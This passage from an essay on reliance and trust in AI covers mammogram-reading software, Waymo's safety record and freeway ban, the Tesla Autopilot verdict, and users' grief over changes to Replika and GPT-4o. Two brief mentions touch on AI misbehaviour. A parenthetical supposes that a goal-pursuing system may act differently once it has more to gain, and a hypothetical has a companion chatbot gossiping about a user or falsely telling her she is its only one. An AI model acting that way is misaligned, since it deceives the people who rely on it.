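A low score on relative AI reliance indicates *underreliance*, and a low score on relative self-reliance indicates *overreliance*.

Imagine a radiologist who starts using an AI system in January and is used to it by December. She reads 100 mammograms in each of those two months. For simplicity, assume that the quality of her first answers doesn't change between January and December, and neither does the quality of the AI's advice.

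| Her first answer | AI's advice | Cases | Final answer right in January | Final answer right in December |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right | Right | 60 | 60 | 60 |
| Wrong | Right | 20 | 8 | 18 |
| Right | Wrong | 10 | 9 | 4 |
| Wrong | Wrong | 10 | 0 | 0 |
| Total | | 100 | 77 | 82 |

Her accuracy has risen from 77 to 82 per cent. She now corrects 18 of 20 mistakes, so her relative AI reliance has risen from 40 to 90 per cent. But she keeps only 4 of the 10 right answers that the AI contradicts, so her relative self-reliance has fallen from 90 to 40 per cent. A hospital that tracked only her accuracy would not notice that the AI's wrong answers now mislead her much more often.

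Whether the change is bad depends on what the mistakes are. If the ten additional cases she corrects in December are healthy women she would have recalled for nothing, and the five additional cases she gets wrong are cancers, most people would prefer January. If the ten are cancers she would have missed and the five are healthy women she recalls for nothing, December is clearly better.

The example also shows that caution can lead to more errors. The AI is right in 80 cases, so in January she would have done better to accept all its advice. Accepting everything would have given her 100 per cent for relative AI reliance and 0 for relative self-reliance. To do well on both measures, she must be able to tell when the AI is wrong.

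One fault of these measures is that they leave out every case where the doctor and the AI agree at first, which is 70 of the 100 here. Older measures count the ten cases where both are wrong as overreliance, because she accepts wrong advice. That seems unfair, since she would have made the same mistakes alone. But leaving these cases out is not quite right either, because she might have looked again if the AI had disagreed.

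The measures also require a record of what the doctor thought before she saw the advice. MASAI's radiologists could see the risk score from the start, so nobody can calculate the measures for them. The breast radiologist Pesapane, in *What should we teach radiology residents now that the algorithm reads too?*, recommends that radiologists form their own view before they open the AI's output and write a brief note whenever they disagree with it. After a year, a department would know where the system tends to fail on its own patients.

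There is less evidence about doctors than the number of experiments suggests. Raees and Papangelis found that 20 of the 22 experiments mostly tested people without relevant expertise, and that seven used a simulated AI. Few followed people for long enough to see their reliance change, as the radiologist's does in the example. In real screening, it would take a long time to collect enough cases in which the AI misses a cancer, since only about one woman in 150 has cancer and the AI misses few of those. Researchers therefore fill their test sets with errors, but readers who see an error every few minutes may not behave as they would at work.

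### Relying on a system that nobody fully understands

Transpara learned to recognise cancer from more than 200,000 examinations. It can mark a suspicious area, but nobody can follow its calculations the way a colleague could follow a radiologist's reasons. Some philosophers and computer scientists think doctors should not rely on a system like this until it is transparent.

The philosopher Juan Durán disagrees. On his view, *computational reliabilism*, people can be justified in believing a system's output without knowing how it arrived at it, if there is good evidence that the system usually gets such things right. Doctors prescribed aspirin for about seventy years before anyone discovered how it worked, and they were not being foolish. *Trust in Medical Artificial Intelligence* lists the four kinds of evidence that Durán and Karin Jongsma ask for:

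- tests of whether the program does what its developers intended and whether its results match reality
- analysis of whether its results hold up when conditions change
- a history of successful and unsuccessful use
- the judgment of experts in the field

The AI in MASAI does well on most of these. Earlier studies had compared its scores with known cancers, a large trial tested it in use, and radiologists looked at every image it scored. The evidence is weakest on how it performs when conditions change, because the trial used one make of machine at one reading centre.

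A history of use is weak evidence that a program is reliable unless somebody has counted its failures. Sánchez describes a program for predicting sepsis, a dangerous reaction to infection, that hundreds of American hospitals had adopted before anyone evaluated it independently. Researchers then tested it on 38,455 hospital stays and found that it missed two thirds of cases and that 88 per cent of its alarms were false. Doctors had not noticed because each of them saw one alarm at a time. Pesapane recalls that American hospitals also widely adopted an earlier generation of software for marking mammograms, and that later studies of hundreds of thousands of women did not find the expected benefit. Durán's criteria would not have justified relying on either program, but a hospital manager might easily have mistaken their popularity for a track record.

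A harder problem for computational reliabilism is that a good record justifies relying on a system in general, but a doctor has to decide about one patient. If the AI gives a low score to a mammogram that worries her, she can't tell from its record which of them is right this time. An explanation of the score might help her decide, but only if it were accurate. Sánchez warns that explanations produced afterwards may not match what the system did, and can make a wrong answer more convincing. Pesapane says that a heatmap, which colours the parts of an image that most influenced the AI, shows "where, not why". For now, it seems sensible to rely on the AI's record by default and let the radiologist overrule the AI, as MASAI did.

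### Whether relying on AI weakens trust in doctors

Computational reliabilism is about reliance. Durán and Pozzi (2025), in *Trust and Trustworthiness in AI*, call whatever trust adds to reliance the "extra factor". For example, patients rely on a physician's training, but they also trust her to act in their interest.

In 2020 the philosopher Joshua Hatherley argued, like Ryan, that people can rely on medical AI but cannot trust it. His more distinctive worry is that AI may reduce the role of trust in medicine even while diagnoses improve. If AI becomes better than doctors at diagnosis, doctors will have good reason to defer to it, and patients will then depend less on doctors, whom they can trust, and more on AI.

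One reply is that doctors have long relied on machines. Patients don't trust a doctor less because a laboratory analyser measured their blood sugar. But as Sánchez points out, an analyser produces a number that the doctor interprets, while many AI systems produce the interpretation. A doctor who can only pass on the system's conclusion has less to offer than one who can explain what a blood test means.

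Another reply is that trust in AI is possible. On Philip Nickel's account, which *Trust in Medical Artificial Intelligence* largely adopts, trusting an AI system means giving it discretion over a medical question. Baier also thought that trust involves leaving some decisions to the other party. On this account, the Malmö hospital trusted Transpara to decide which mammograms needed a second reader, because nobody went through its choices one by one. The hospital did not trust it to decide whom to recall. This distinction is useful, but it doesn't remove Hatherley's worry, because the patient still needs a person to complain to if the AI fails. As Durán and Pozzi summarise Nickel's view, the expectations are about the AI, but its designers have to meet them.

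Andrea Ferrario and colleagues go further and describe a kind of trust that requires no moral expectations. It is much like Nguyen's unquestioning attitude, except that the doctor must first have found the system reliable. Radiologists may well come to trust a good system in this way, but the eye-tracking experiment suggests that doing so is risky when an image has no marks.

Hatherley's prediction about doctors is partly a factual claim, and there is little evidence for or against it. Hardly any women opted out of the MASAI trial, but this is only weak evidence that AI did not put them off, because they were included unless they opted out, and some may not have read the letter closely. Pesapane reports that women are more interested in discussing the use of AI than radiologists had assumed, which could equally reflect curiosity or distrust.

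The worry also applies more to some parts of medicine than to others. In breast screening, a woman meets the radiographer who takes the images but usually not the radiologist who reads them, so there is little personal relationship for AI to damage. The worry is stronger for a cancer specialist who discusses treatment with the same patient for months. If she recommends chemotherapy only because a program did, and can't say why it suits this patient, the patient may reasonably wonder what the specialist contributes.

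AI can also affect whether doctors trust their patients. Durán and Pozzi give the example of NarxCare, a system in the United States that estimates how likely a patient is to misuse painkillers. A doctor may disbelieve a patient with a high score even when she is telling the truth about her pain. The patient might then trust the doctor less, for a reason unrelated to how well AI makes diagnoses.

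### Whom the patient trusts

A woman who goes for screening can evaluate neither Transpara nor the radiologist. Durán and Pozzi mention Zholia Alemi, who practised as a psychiatrist for more than 20 years without medical qualifications. Her patients had no obvious way to know this. They depended on hospitals and regulators to keep out impostors, just as a woman in a screening programme depends on them to keep out bad software.

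*Trust in Medical Artificial Intelligence* argues that people's reasons for trusting matter even when their trust is deserved. A patient may trust an excellent doctor only because the doctor knows her sister-in-law, or an excellent AI system only because it is convenient. She will come to no harm this time, but the same reasons would lead her to trust a bad doctor or system. She doesn't need to read the trials herself to have a better reason. A regulator's approval is a good reason if the regulator demands proper trials, though the history of the earlier mammogram software shows that approval alone can mislead.

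The most natural answer is that she trusts the screening programme and its staff, and that they rely on the AI on her behalf. Simion and Kelp could add that a system that finds tumours meets the main obligation of its function. But people chose the system, set the score at which a second radiologist checks the mammogram, and promised her a competent reading.

Suppose the AI gives a woman's mammogram a score of 4, one radiologist reads it and clears it, and 14 months later she has cancer. Whether anyone let her down depends on what the radiologist and the hospital did. If the radiologist looked carefully and the screening programme had good evidence for its methods, she was very unlucky, but nobody betrayed her, since screening without AI misses cancers too. If the radiologist cleared the image without really looking because 4 is a low score, the radiologist let her down. If the hospital had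 noticed that a new version of the software was missing more cancers, but kept using it because it was short of staff, she would be right to feel betrayed by the hospital.

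## Driverless taxis and driver assistance: how far a track record reaches

The Swedish trial could count its AI's failures within a few years because about one woman in 150 had cancer. Deaths on the road are much rarer. In 2013, 1.09 people died for every 100 million miles that Americans drove, so a driverless car could go millions of miles without killing anyone and still be several times as deadly as the average human driver.

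### How many miles it takes

Suppose a car has the same small chance *p* of failing on every mile. Its chance of completing *n* miles without a failure is (1 − p)ⁿ. If that chance is only 5 per cent and the car nevertheless completes the distance, statisticians say with 95 per cent confidence that its failure rate is below p. The distance it needs is

n = ln(0.05) ÷ ln(1 − p) ≈ 3 ÷ p

The approximation works because ln(0.05) is about −3 and, when p is small, ln(1 − p) is very close to −p. So 300 jumps without a failure show that a parachute fails on fewer than about 1 jump in 100.

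In *Driving to Safety* (2016), Kalra and Paddock of the RAND Corporation estimated that a company would have to drive its driverless cars about 275 million miles without a death to show that they kill no more people per mile than human drivers do. A hundred cars going day and night at 25 miles an hour would take 12.5 years to cover that distance. A single death along the way would raise the distance required to about 435 million miles.

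It takes much longer to show that driverless cars are slightly safer than human drivers. A test with an 80 per cent chance of detecting a 20 per cent reduction in deaths needs about 11 billion miles, and one with the same chance of detecting a 5 per cent reduction needs 215 billion. Kalra and Paddock concluded that test-driving could not prove a car safe before it went on sale.

The formula also assumes that the next mile will be like the earlier ones. A million dry miles say little about snow, and a record that belongs to last year's software may not hold for this year's. (The assumption is shakier still for a system that pursues goals, which may behave differently once it has more to gain.)

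### Waymo's record on city streets

Waymo, a driverless taxi company owned by Google's parent, Alphabet, has the best record so far. By the end of June 2026 its cars had driven 271.3 million miles with nobody at the wheel. By Waymo's own analysis, they had 82 per cent fewer crashes causing injury than average human drivers would have had over the same distance in the same areas. Its figures imply about 183 such crashes, compared with about 1,024 for human drivers. They also imply about 3 crashes that seriously injured or killed someone, compared with about 58 for human drivers.

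Waymo can't compare its crashes directly with those in police records, because it has to report even minor ones and ordinary drivers often report nothing. It counts every crash in which one of its cars made contact and somebody was hurt, whoever was at fault. For human drivers, it uses police records from the counties where it operates, leaving out freeways. It raises the human figure because a federal estimate suggests the police never hear about 32 per cent of injury crashes. It also gives more weight to the parts of each city where its cars drive most, since some areas are much more dangerous than others.

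Without the correction for unreported crashes, the human rate would fall from 3.77 to about 2.56 injury crashes per million miles, but Waymo's rate of 0.67 would still be 74 per cent lower. An independent study by the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety covered about 50 million driverless miles and found 81 per cent fewer injury crashes, as ConsumerAffairs' *Waymo driverless cars crash less often than human drivers, IIHS study finds* reports. The cars did slightly worse than people in Austin, but they drove too few miles there for the difference to mean much.

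The average human driver is a fairly low standard, because the average includes people who are drunk, exhausted or looking at their phones, and many people drive old cars. Infobae's *Los carros Waymo sin conductor de Google lograron 82% menos accidentes* (2026) reports that some critics think the comparison mostly shows the value of automatic emergency braking. A study of insurance claims partly answers them, since Waymo's cars had 90 per cent fewer injury claims than recent human-driven cars. But nobody knows how many miles sober, attentive people drive, so nobody can calculate their crash rate in the same way. A careful driver shouldn't assume that taking a Waymo would cut her own risk by 82 per cent.

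Speed may also explain part of the difference, because slower crashes hurt fewer people. Jacobs notes in *Waymo robotaxis crashed 68% less often than human drivers* that half of Waymo's crashes in the independent study happened on streets with limits under 25 miles an hour, compared with 8 per cent of human drivers' crashes.

### What the record shows about deaths

Waymo's total is close to the 275 million miles in the RAND calculation, but it includes a death. *Data* (2026), an Arizona news report, describes a fatal crash in September 2025 in which a motorcyclist ran into the back of a Waymo and fell into the road. Another car then hit him and drove off. Few people would blame the Waymo, but the figures for human drivers also include deaths that were not the driver's fault, so a fair count has to include this one.

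At the national rate, about three people would die in 271 million miles. Even if the motorcyclist's death were the only one involving a Waymo, cars as dangerous as human drivers would have one death or none over that distance about 20 per cent of the time by chance. The national rate is also a rough standard for taxis on city streets, since it includes freeways and country roads. Waymo says it has driven too few miles to report deaths separately.

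Indirect evidence suggests that Waymo's cars save lives. A car that has 95 per cent fewer serious crashes will probably have fewer fatal ones too. Waymo has also reconstructed fatal crashes in Chandler, Arizona, and simulated its software in place of each driver. The software avoided every crash when it replaced the driver who had started the crash, and 82 per cent when it replaced the other driver. This is encouraging, but crashes that people caused can't reveal mistakes that only a machine would make.

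These miles also come from successive software versions, as Bryan Reimer, who studies automated vehicles at MIT, points out in *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans* (Sataua, 2026). Waymo replies that most of the miles are recent and that it tests each version before release. The reply is reasonable, but it means that a passenger relies partly on the company's testing, which the crash figures support only indirectly.

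### The freeway suspension

Waymo began taking passengers on freeways in November 2025. Its staff knew that the cars' record on city streets was not enough to show how they would perform there. Baron's *In US first, pioneering robotaxi company Waymo will take to freeways* reports that co-chief executive Tekedra Mawakana said that month that on freeways "the edge cases are different", and that one of the company's engineering directors mentioned construction and police activity.

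In May 2026 Waymo stopped its freeway rides because its cars had been driving into construction zones. Its June recall report described more than a dozen cases, according to *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents* (Potter, 2026). Waymo changed the software and gradually resumed the rides from late July. On 5 November, three of its cars entered a closed section of Route 101 near Burlingame. The next day, another tried to pass highway patrol cars that were holding back traffic in San Francisco, and an officer had to swerve in front of it.

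On 11 November, California's Department of Motor Vehicles barred Waymo's driverless cars from the state's freeways, calling the cars an "imminent hazard to public safety". Waymo also paused driverless freeway rides in its other markets. It says the construction-zone incidents caused no collisions or injuries.

The ban is consistent with the safety data. The 82 per cent figure excludes freeways, and a crash count doesn't include cars that enter a construction zone without hitting anything. The department was responding to how easily the cars could have hit someone, which is close to what Pritchard means by a lack of modal safety.

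### How a good average can hide a bad case

Even on the streets that the record does cover, an average can conceal a serious weakness. Imagine a driverless car that is excellent on ordinary streets but terrible near road closures, which make up one mile in a thousand. These rates are invented:

| Where | Share of miles | Injury crashes per million miles, human drivers | Injury crashes per million miles, driverless cars |
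|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary streets | 99.9% | 4 | 0.7 |
| Near road closures | 0.1% | 10 | 100 |
| All miles | 100% | 4.01 | 0.80 |

The car has 80 per cent fewer injury crashes than human drivers overall, but ten times as many near closures. After 271 million miles it would have had about 27 crashes there. To notice them, a reader would need to see the crashes sorted by place, not just the total. Phil Koopman, an expert on driverless car safety, has a similar complaint about company safety dashboards, which he thinks can work as publicity and play down unusual situations.

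If the same car had no crashes at all near closures, it would still have driven only about 271,000 miles there. By the formula, that many miles without a crash show only that its crash rate there is below about 11 per million miles. Human drivers' rate in the example is 10, so a record long enough to be very convincing about ordinary streets would not even show that the car was as good as a person near closures.

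The evidence may be weaker still, because the formula treats each mile as an independent trial. Cars with the same software are likely to misread a row of cones in the same way, as the three Waymos on Route 101 apparently did, whereas if one person misreads it, the next driver may well read it correctly. Sending a thousand of these cars past the same closure therefore tests the software less thoroughly than sending them past a thousand different ones.

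The average also matters less to some people than to others. A passenger who takes many trips across a city gets roughly the average risk. A road worker meets the cars only at closures, so their safety elsewhere doesn't protect her, and in the example she would be much safer if people drove.

A driverless car's reliability therefore depends on where and when it is driving. People can trust a neighbour to water the plants but not to look after a child, and they can likewise rely on a car on city streets in dry weather but not on a freeway with half its lanes shut. Engineers call the conditions a system is designed for its *operational design domain*. Reliance on the system is warranted only in conditions that the evidence covers.

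The domain that a track record covers can be hard to state in advance. "City streets in Phoenix", for example, doesn't specify whether flooded streets are included. CBS News' *California DMV blocks Waymo robotaxis from freeways after construction zone incidents* lists flooded streets, stopped school buses and a power cut, as well as construction zones, among the things that have caused Waymo problems.

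Passengers can't be expected to work this out. They usually have no say in which freeway the car takes, and they can do little if it heads for a row of cones. One passenger told CBS News that when his car sped up in a construction zone in May, he thought he and his fiancée were going to die. The company has to keep its cars within conditions they can handle, and a regulator can make it do so.

It is less certain whether the ban makes people safer. Human drivers also enter construction zones, and some passengers will now make the same trips with a human driver, who may be worse on freeways overall. Waymo has driven too few freeway miles to publish a comparison. But the department had a good reason to act without one. Waymo's cars were still driving into construction zones after the company had identified the problem and changed its software, which was evidence against its claim to have fixed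 the fault, however well the cars drove elsewhere.

### Systems that someone has to watch

Many private cars have driver assistance, which steers and controls the speed but requires a person to watch the road and take over when necessary. Waymo's record is not evidence of how safe these systems are, because their safety depends on the driver as well as the software, and drivers can get worse at watching the road and taking over as the software improves.

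Suppose one system makes a dangerous mistake every 100 miles. Its driver stays alert and fails to correct only 1 mistake in 10,000, so the car crashes once in a million miles. A better system makes a dangerous mistake every 5,000 miles, which for many people is months of driving. By then the driver has relaxed and fails to correct 1 mistake in 100. The car now crashes once in 500,000 miles, twice as often as the first, even though its software makes dangerous mistakes one-fiftieth as often.

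These numbers are made up, but the driver's mistake is easy to understand. Radiologists face the same automation bias, but a driver has only a second or two to recover from it. The mistake may also feel like learning from experience. Someone who has driven 10,000 miles with driver assistance and never had to intervene will naturally think that it works. By the formula, she can be confident only that it needs her less often than about once every 3,300 miles. A system that needed her that often would be very dangerous if she stopped watching, since American drivers have a reported crash only about once every 526,000 miles.

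### Benavides v. Tesla

On 25 April 2019, George McGee was driving a Tesla Model S in Key Largo, Florida, with Autopilot, the company's driver assistance system, switched on. He dropped his phone and bent down to look for it. The car went through an intersection at about 62 miles an hour and hit a parked Chevrolet Tahoe, killing Naibel Benavides Leon, 22, and badly injuring her boyfriend, Dillon Angulo.

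Her estate and Angulo sued Tesla, which blamed McGee. He admitted that he had not been driving safely but testified that he had expected Autopilot to avoid the collision. In June 2025, according to Stempel (2025), Judge Beth Bloom ruled that his admission did not automatically make him solely responsible. She let a claim about inadequate warnings go to trial, partly because drivers might have trouble finding the risks in the manual on the car's touchscreen. She dismissed a claim of negligent misrepresentation.

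Marquette Law School's *Jury Awards $242 Million in First Verdict Against Tesla* (2025) describes the two main criticisms of Autopilot's design, which were that Tesla let drivers switch it on on roads it wasn't designed for and that the car did too little to make sure they were paying attention. The plaintiffs also argued that the name exaggerated what Autopilot could do. Pilots know that an aircraft's autopilot needs supervision, but car buyers may not.

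The first criticism marks an important difference from Waymo, which decides where its cars will drive themselves and doesn't let passengers send them anywhere else. Tesla left that decision largely to the driver, who had to know the system's limits and remember them each time he turned onto a smaller road, without any reminder of them in the system's name.

In August 2025 the jury found McGee 67 per cent responsible and Tesla 33 per cent. It set compensation at $129 million, of which Tesla's share was about $42.6 million, and added $200 million in punitive damages, as Reuters (2025) reported. McGee had already settled with the plaintiffs and was not a defendant.

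Dividing the blame seems sensible, whatever the exact shares should be. McGee's reliance was unwarranted because the system required a driver's attention, and he was looking for his phone at 62 miles an hour. But a company can share the blame for unwarranted reliance that it encouraged or could easily have prevented. The verdict is weaker evidence about the effect of the name itself. The jury heard about the name together with the other complaints, so the outcome does not show that McGee would have kept his eyes on the road if Tesla had called the system something else.

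In February 2026 Bloom refused to overturn the verdict, saying that the evidence "more than supports" it (Insurance Journal, 2026). Tesla appealed. *Tesla Asks 11th Circ. To Vacate $243M Fatal Crash Verdict* (Curley, 2026) reports that in November the company was still arguing that McGee's recklessness had caused the crash and that the car had no defect.

Benavides and Angulo were bystanders, and neither had relied on Autopilot. Marquette Law School points out that most people who die in Autopilot crashes are the drivers. If McGee had been killed instead, and a jury had divided the responsibility the same way, his family would have received nothing in most states, because he was mostly to blame.

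## Companion chatbots: whether users who feel betrayed have been betrayed

A driver may overestimate Autopilot, but he is unlikely to think it cares about him. The company Luka sells a chatbot called Replika as "The AI companion who cares". Subscribers can make it their friend, partner or spouse. Roughly half of its users are in a romantic relationship with it, according to *Lessons From an App Update at Replika AI* (De Freitas, Castelo and colleagues, 2024). When Luka changed the chatbot in 2023, many users reacted as if a partner had left them.

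### Replika in 2023

In February 2023 Italy's data protection authority ordered Luka to stop processing Italians' data, citing reports that children could see sexual content on its chatbot Replika. Luka tightened its age checks and, without warning, removed sexual roleplay for users everywhere. A companion that used to return a user's advances now replied "let's change the subject". Users wrote on Reddit of heartbreak and sexual rejection, and moderators posted links to suicide prevention hotlines. In late March Luka let people who had signed up before February go back to the earlier version.

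De Freitas and colleagues collected 12,793 Reddit posts by 3,784 users from January and February of that year. Posts mentioning mental health problems rose from 4 out of 3,072 before the change to 63 out of 9,721 after it. Their share grew fivefold but stayed below one post in 150. Posts mentioning refunds rose from 3 to 321.

The researchers also asked 120 users to imagine that Replika or something else no longer existed. The users expected losing Replika to disappoint them about as much as losing a favourite app, but they expected to mourn Replika more. On average, they rated their expected mourning at 64 out of 100 for Replika and 75 for a pet. These users came from Replika's online communities, so they were probably more attached to it than most users.

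### GPT-4o in 2025 and 2026

GPT-4o was the default model in ChatGPT, a general-purpose chatbot, for 451 days. On 7 August 2025 OpenAI replaced it with GPT-5 and removed it for most users, then brought it back within days after protests. In September OpenAI confirmed that ChatGPT might switch to another model when a conversation turned to emotional subjects, regardless of which model the user had chosen. OpenAI withdrew GPT-4o from ChatGPT on 13 February 2026, with about two weeks' notice.

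The protesters used the hashtag #keep4o. *Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human* (Lai, 2026) analysed 1,482 of their English-language posts, from 381 accounts, during the first removal. About 27 per cent of the posts expressed attachment to the model, and 13 per cent described depending on it for work or other tasks. One user had a companion called Rui and wrote that without GPT-4o "he's not Rui". Another used the model as a partner in a creative business and called its sudden removal a huge blow.

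Wu (2026), in *The User Side of AI Model Lifecycles*, followed the protest until the end of March 2026 and collected 61,846 posts from 6,270 accounts. Of the 22,879 posts that gave a reason for keeping the model, 37 per cent mentioned trust, emotional support or the continuity of a relationship, and 29 per cent appealed to users' rights or fair treatment (a post could count towards two categories). Wu put trust and emotional support in the same category, so the figure doesn't show how many people thought they had trusted GPT-4o. Both studies also leave out users who didn't notice that the model had gone or didn't mind.

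### When a whole service closes

A companion can also disappear because its service closes. Jaime Banks studied users of Soulmate, a companion app that shut down. According to Lai, they described the ending as a deletion, a departure or a death. Some who thought of their companion as portable tried to recreate it on another service. Others, who thought it existed only in the app, grieved as they would for someone who had died.

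A user may also wonder who will get her conversations if the company closes or is sold. *Alignment Is Not Enough* (2026) reports that some Replika users had told the chatbot secrets they had not told any human.

### Who turns to chatbots for company and advice

People who post about losing a companion are a small and devoted group. Gallup and the Digital Wellness Lab at Boston Children's Hospital surveyed a broader group of 15,925 people aged 15 to 22 in 16 countries between May and August 2026. Pplware's *Amigos reais ou virtuais?* reports that in the median country, 33 per cent had used AI as a companion or friend and 68 per cent had asked it for advice about a worry or decision. The share who had used it as a companion or friend was 50 per cent among people who used AI every day.

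People can use AI for company without depending on it. About 93 per cent of the young people had a friend they saw in person. Gault (2026) reports in *Massive New Study Shows How Young People Feel About AI Companions* that in most countries users were more likely to rate the quality of their AI companionship as medium than as high or low. Almost half of the Australians with an AI companion called the relationship high quality, but only 12 per cent of the Poles did. Comparisons between countries need some caution because Gallup used non-random online samples in 14 of them, according to Infobae's *Un tercio de los jóvenes de 15 a 22 años usa chatbots* (2026).

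In one survey, young people who used AI as a companion had about 70 per cent higher odds of reporting a high level of loneliness, after adjustment for other factors. If 25 per cent of the others were very lonely, for example, about 36 per cent of the companion users would be. The survey does not show that AI companions cause loneliness, because lonely people may be more likely to seek out a chatbot, or something else may explain both the loneliness and the chatbot use.

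Asking for advice was twice as common as seeking company, and people don't always want an adviser who agrees with them. Park, Varadarajan and colleagues (2026), in *Right Advice, Wrong Reasons*, gave 121 adults in the United States and Britain eight everyday dilemmas, such as whether to attend a close friend's birthday party or stay at home and prepare for a work presentation. The researchers first used a questionnaire to find out what each person valued. Someone who valued friendship over achievement then saw replies from three AI advisers:

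| What the adviser shared with her | Its advice | How often participants chose an adviser of this kind |
|---|---|---|
| Her reasons, but not her decision | Stay at home, because caring for a friend also means not overextending yourself | 40% |
| Her reasons and her decision | Go, because being there shows that you care | 31% |
| Her decision, but not her reasons | Go, because it will strengthen your reputation | 29% |

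Perhaps participants liked hearing the other side from an adviser that took their values seriously. But Park and colleagues inferred "her decision" from the questionnaire instead of asking people what they would do, so some participants may have chosen the adviser that agreed with them after all.

Participants were much less willing to let an adviser act for them than to consult one. For tasks such as handling a conflict with someone close or screening job candidates, they turned down all three advisers 12 per cent of the time when choosing whom to consult, and 38 per cent when choosing whom to let act on their behalf. That caution seems sensible. The researchers had produced a case for either decision from either value, so participants could infer little from an adviser's reasons about what it would do. When a friend argues from loyalty, by contrast, you learn something about how she will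 behave next time.

### Whether the feeling is a mistake

The simplest explanation for why users feel betrayed is that they have mistaken a program for a person, which is plausible for some of them. *Alignment Is Not Enough* describes research in which users felt that Replika had needs and emotions that they had to attend to. A man who feels that Replika has rejected him sexually seems to assume that it used to want him.

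But much of what users described was grief, and people can grieve without making this mistake. They grieve for houses and pets, and a widow can mourn her husband without thinking he betrayed her by dying. The owner of the creative business lost something real, whatever GPT-4o was. So grief alone doesn't show that users were wrong about what they had lost, or that anyone had wronged them.

Users may instead have been mistaken about the replacement. Many #keep4o posts called GPT-4o's successors cold or soulless. *Empathy Is Not What Changed* (2026) tested this complaint and concluded that the models' empathy had not changed. But an equally empathetic successor could still fail to replace GPT-4o for these users, just as an equally kind stranger would not replace a friend.

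In *Is it possible to trust Artificial Intelligence (AI)?*, Pepijn Al argues more carefully that trust in AI is out of place. He starts from Karen Jones's idea that trustworthy people respond to being counted on. On his view, trust works as a signal. If you tell a friend a secret and let her know you are counting on her, she has an extra reason to keep it, which makes it safer for you to depend on her. But expecting your car not to break down doesn't make it more reliable, and YouTube doesn't recommend better videos to people who trust it. Al concludes that people merely rely on AI, and that it makes no sense to accuse Google Maps of betrayal. He thinks dogs can be trustworthy because they respond to trust, and hospitals can be trustworthy because the people in them do.

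Chatbots are a harder case for Al than maps are, because a chatbot may well answer differently if a user writes that she is counting on an honest answer. Friends also learn that we depend on them largely from what we say, which weakens the reply Al could give, that the chatbot is reacting to her sentence and not to her dependence. The Replika episode suggests a better defence, because a companion could not keep its character once Luka had changed the software, however often a user told it that she needed it.

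One can also object that Al has explained the purpose of trust, which may not settle what trust is. Someone who trusts a swindler also gets no benefit from the signal, but still trusts him. If this objection is right, trusting a chatbot may be possible but unwise.

Al's practical advice, to hold the developers responsible, fits the events of August 2025 well. OpenAI brought GPT-4o back within days because users blamed the company, and blaming the model itself would have achieved nothing.

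Digital humanists also object to talk of trust, because they hold that people act for reasons of their own while computers only simulate doing so. In 2026 *AI and Ethics* published a version of this argument about therapy chatbots. On this view, a patient's trust in a therapist is a relationship between two people, one of whom has taken responsibility for the other. When a chatbot writes "I understand", nobody has understood anything, so talk of trust may encourage a person in distress to expect care that no one is giving.

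The warning is fair, but patients need more from a therapist than her feelings. They also count on her to keep their secrets, know the limits of her competence and get help in an emergency, and she can do this for a patient she doesn't much like. On Hawley's account, trust concerns commitments of this kind, and a clinic that offers a chatbot can take on many of them. The patient could then trust the clinic and rely on the chatbot. Avoiding the word "trust" would not stop patients from confiding in the program, and they would still need a way to describe what the clinic had done if it leaked their conversations.

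### Whether a chatbot can betray someone

*AI Gossip* (2025) reports that some Replika users felt betrayed both by their Replika and by the company, Luka. But even if Replika was a person, it was a victim of the change, because Luka altered its character overnight without asking it. If a surgeon operated on your husband's brain and he woke up cold towards you, you would be heartbroken, but it would be unfair to accuse your husband of betraying you. The same is true of GPT-4o, and many of its users seem to have thought so. Lai found that they mourned the model and accused the people who had removed it of cruelty.

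It would make more sense to blame a chatbot if it had done something harmful itself. *AI Gossip* describes a hypothetical user who discovers that her Replika has been gossiping about her. In an experiment by De Freitas and colleagues with 302 users of AI companions, one group imagined that an upgrade had let their companion be in love with more than 600 other users at once. They rated their mourning at 40 out of 100, while people who imagined only that its command of language had improved rated theirs at 21. If the companion had told a user that she was the only one, she could reasonably say that it had told her something false.

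It is doubtful that a companion chatbot could betray a user. *Alignment Is Not Enough* argues for a relational account of moral standing, and on such accounts a chatbot might come to matter morally through its relationships with people. But a being can matter morally without being able to wrong anyone. A baby, for example, matters a great deal to its family but cannot betray them. Betrayal would seem to require something like a commitment, and it is hard to see how a present-day chatbot could commit itself to staying with a user when it has no say in whether it will exist next week.

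### Whether the company betrayed them

Hawley allows for unspoken commitments, but Luka made much of its commitment to users explicit. It promised in its slogan that Replika was "Always here to listen and talk". It also described the spouse option as a chance to exchange vows, and sold lifetime subscriptions for $299.99.

Luka also had a partial excuse, because a regulator had intervened to protect children and no company should ignore that. But the order concerned Italy, and Luka could have warned adults elsewhere before it changed their companions. A newspaper that drops its crossword owes subscribers a refund at most, but Luka had encouraged people to put part of their emotional lives in its care, and it treated the change as if it were equally minor. Those users had good reason to feel betrayed by Luka. Some of their pain may have been what Nguyen describes, when something that has become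 part of a person stops working, and this can happen without anyone being at fault. Still, Goldberg's point that users of instruments are entitled to expect certain things of the makers applies more strongly when the makers say the product cares.

The case against OpenAI is weaker, because it offered ChatGPT for general use. It also had a reason to move people off GPT-4o, since it counted a reduction in "unhealthy levels of emotional reliance" among GPT-5's improvements. A company doesn't have to keep offering a harmful product because people are attached to it. But concern for people who rely too much on a model is a reason to withdraw it gradually, and OpenAI removed GPT-4o without notice in August 2025. During the launch of GPT-5, OpenAI also asked GPT-4o to write its own eulogy, and a member of its technical staff later wrote of hoping that the model "dies soon". Users can accept a painful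 decision more easily than signs that the company finds their loss funny.

The anger came from more than attachment. In Lai's sample, 28 per cent of the posts that mentioned a loss of choice used the language of rights, compared with 15 per cent of the others. The posts that mentioned a loss of choice were not clearly more likely to use the language of friendship or grief. A user can therefore object to the company's power over the product without believing anything false about the product. That objection was weaker by February 2026, because OpenAI had given notice and users had already seen the model disappear once.

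### What a company would have to promise

If it is the company that can betray users, its promises could make it warranted to depend on a companion. The most obvious promise is to give notice before changing a companion's character and to let users keep the old version for a stated period. There is some evidence that this would help. De Freitas and colleagues asked 320 users of AI companions to imagine an update. Those whose companion turned cold rated their mourning at 51 out of 100 if they could not go back to the old version, and at 39 if they could. That is still far above the 8 reported by people who imagined an update that changed nothing. Offering this last group the old version raised their rating to 16, perhaps because it made them suspect a hidden change.

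The promise would have to cover partial changes too. Under the arrangement that OpenAI confirmed in September 2025, a user could select GPT-4o and get another model when she was most upset. There may be good safety reasons for this, but the company should tell her when it happens and give her someone to complain to. *Technically Love* (2026), a study of Reddit posts about romance with AI, found that several users, especially of Replika, could not reach the company about deleted chats or unexplained restrictions.

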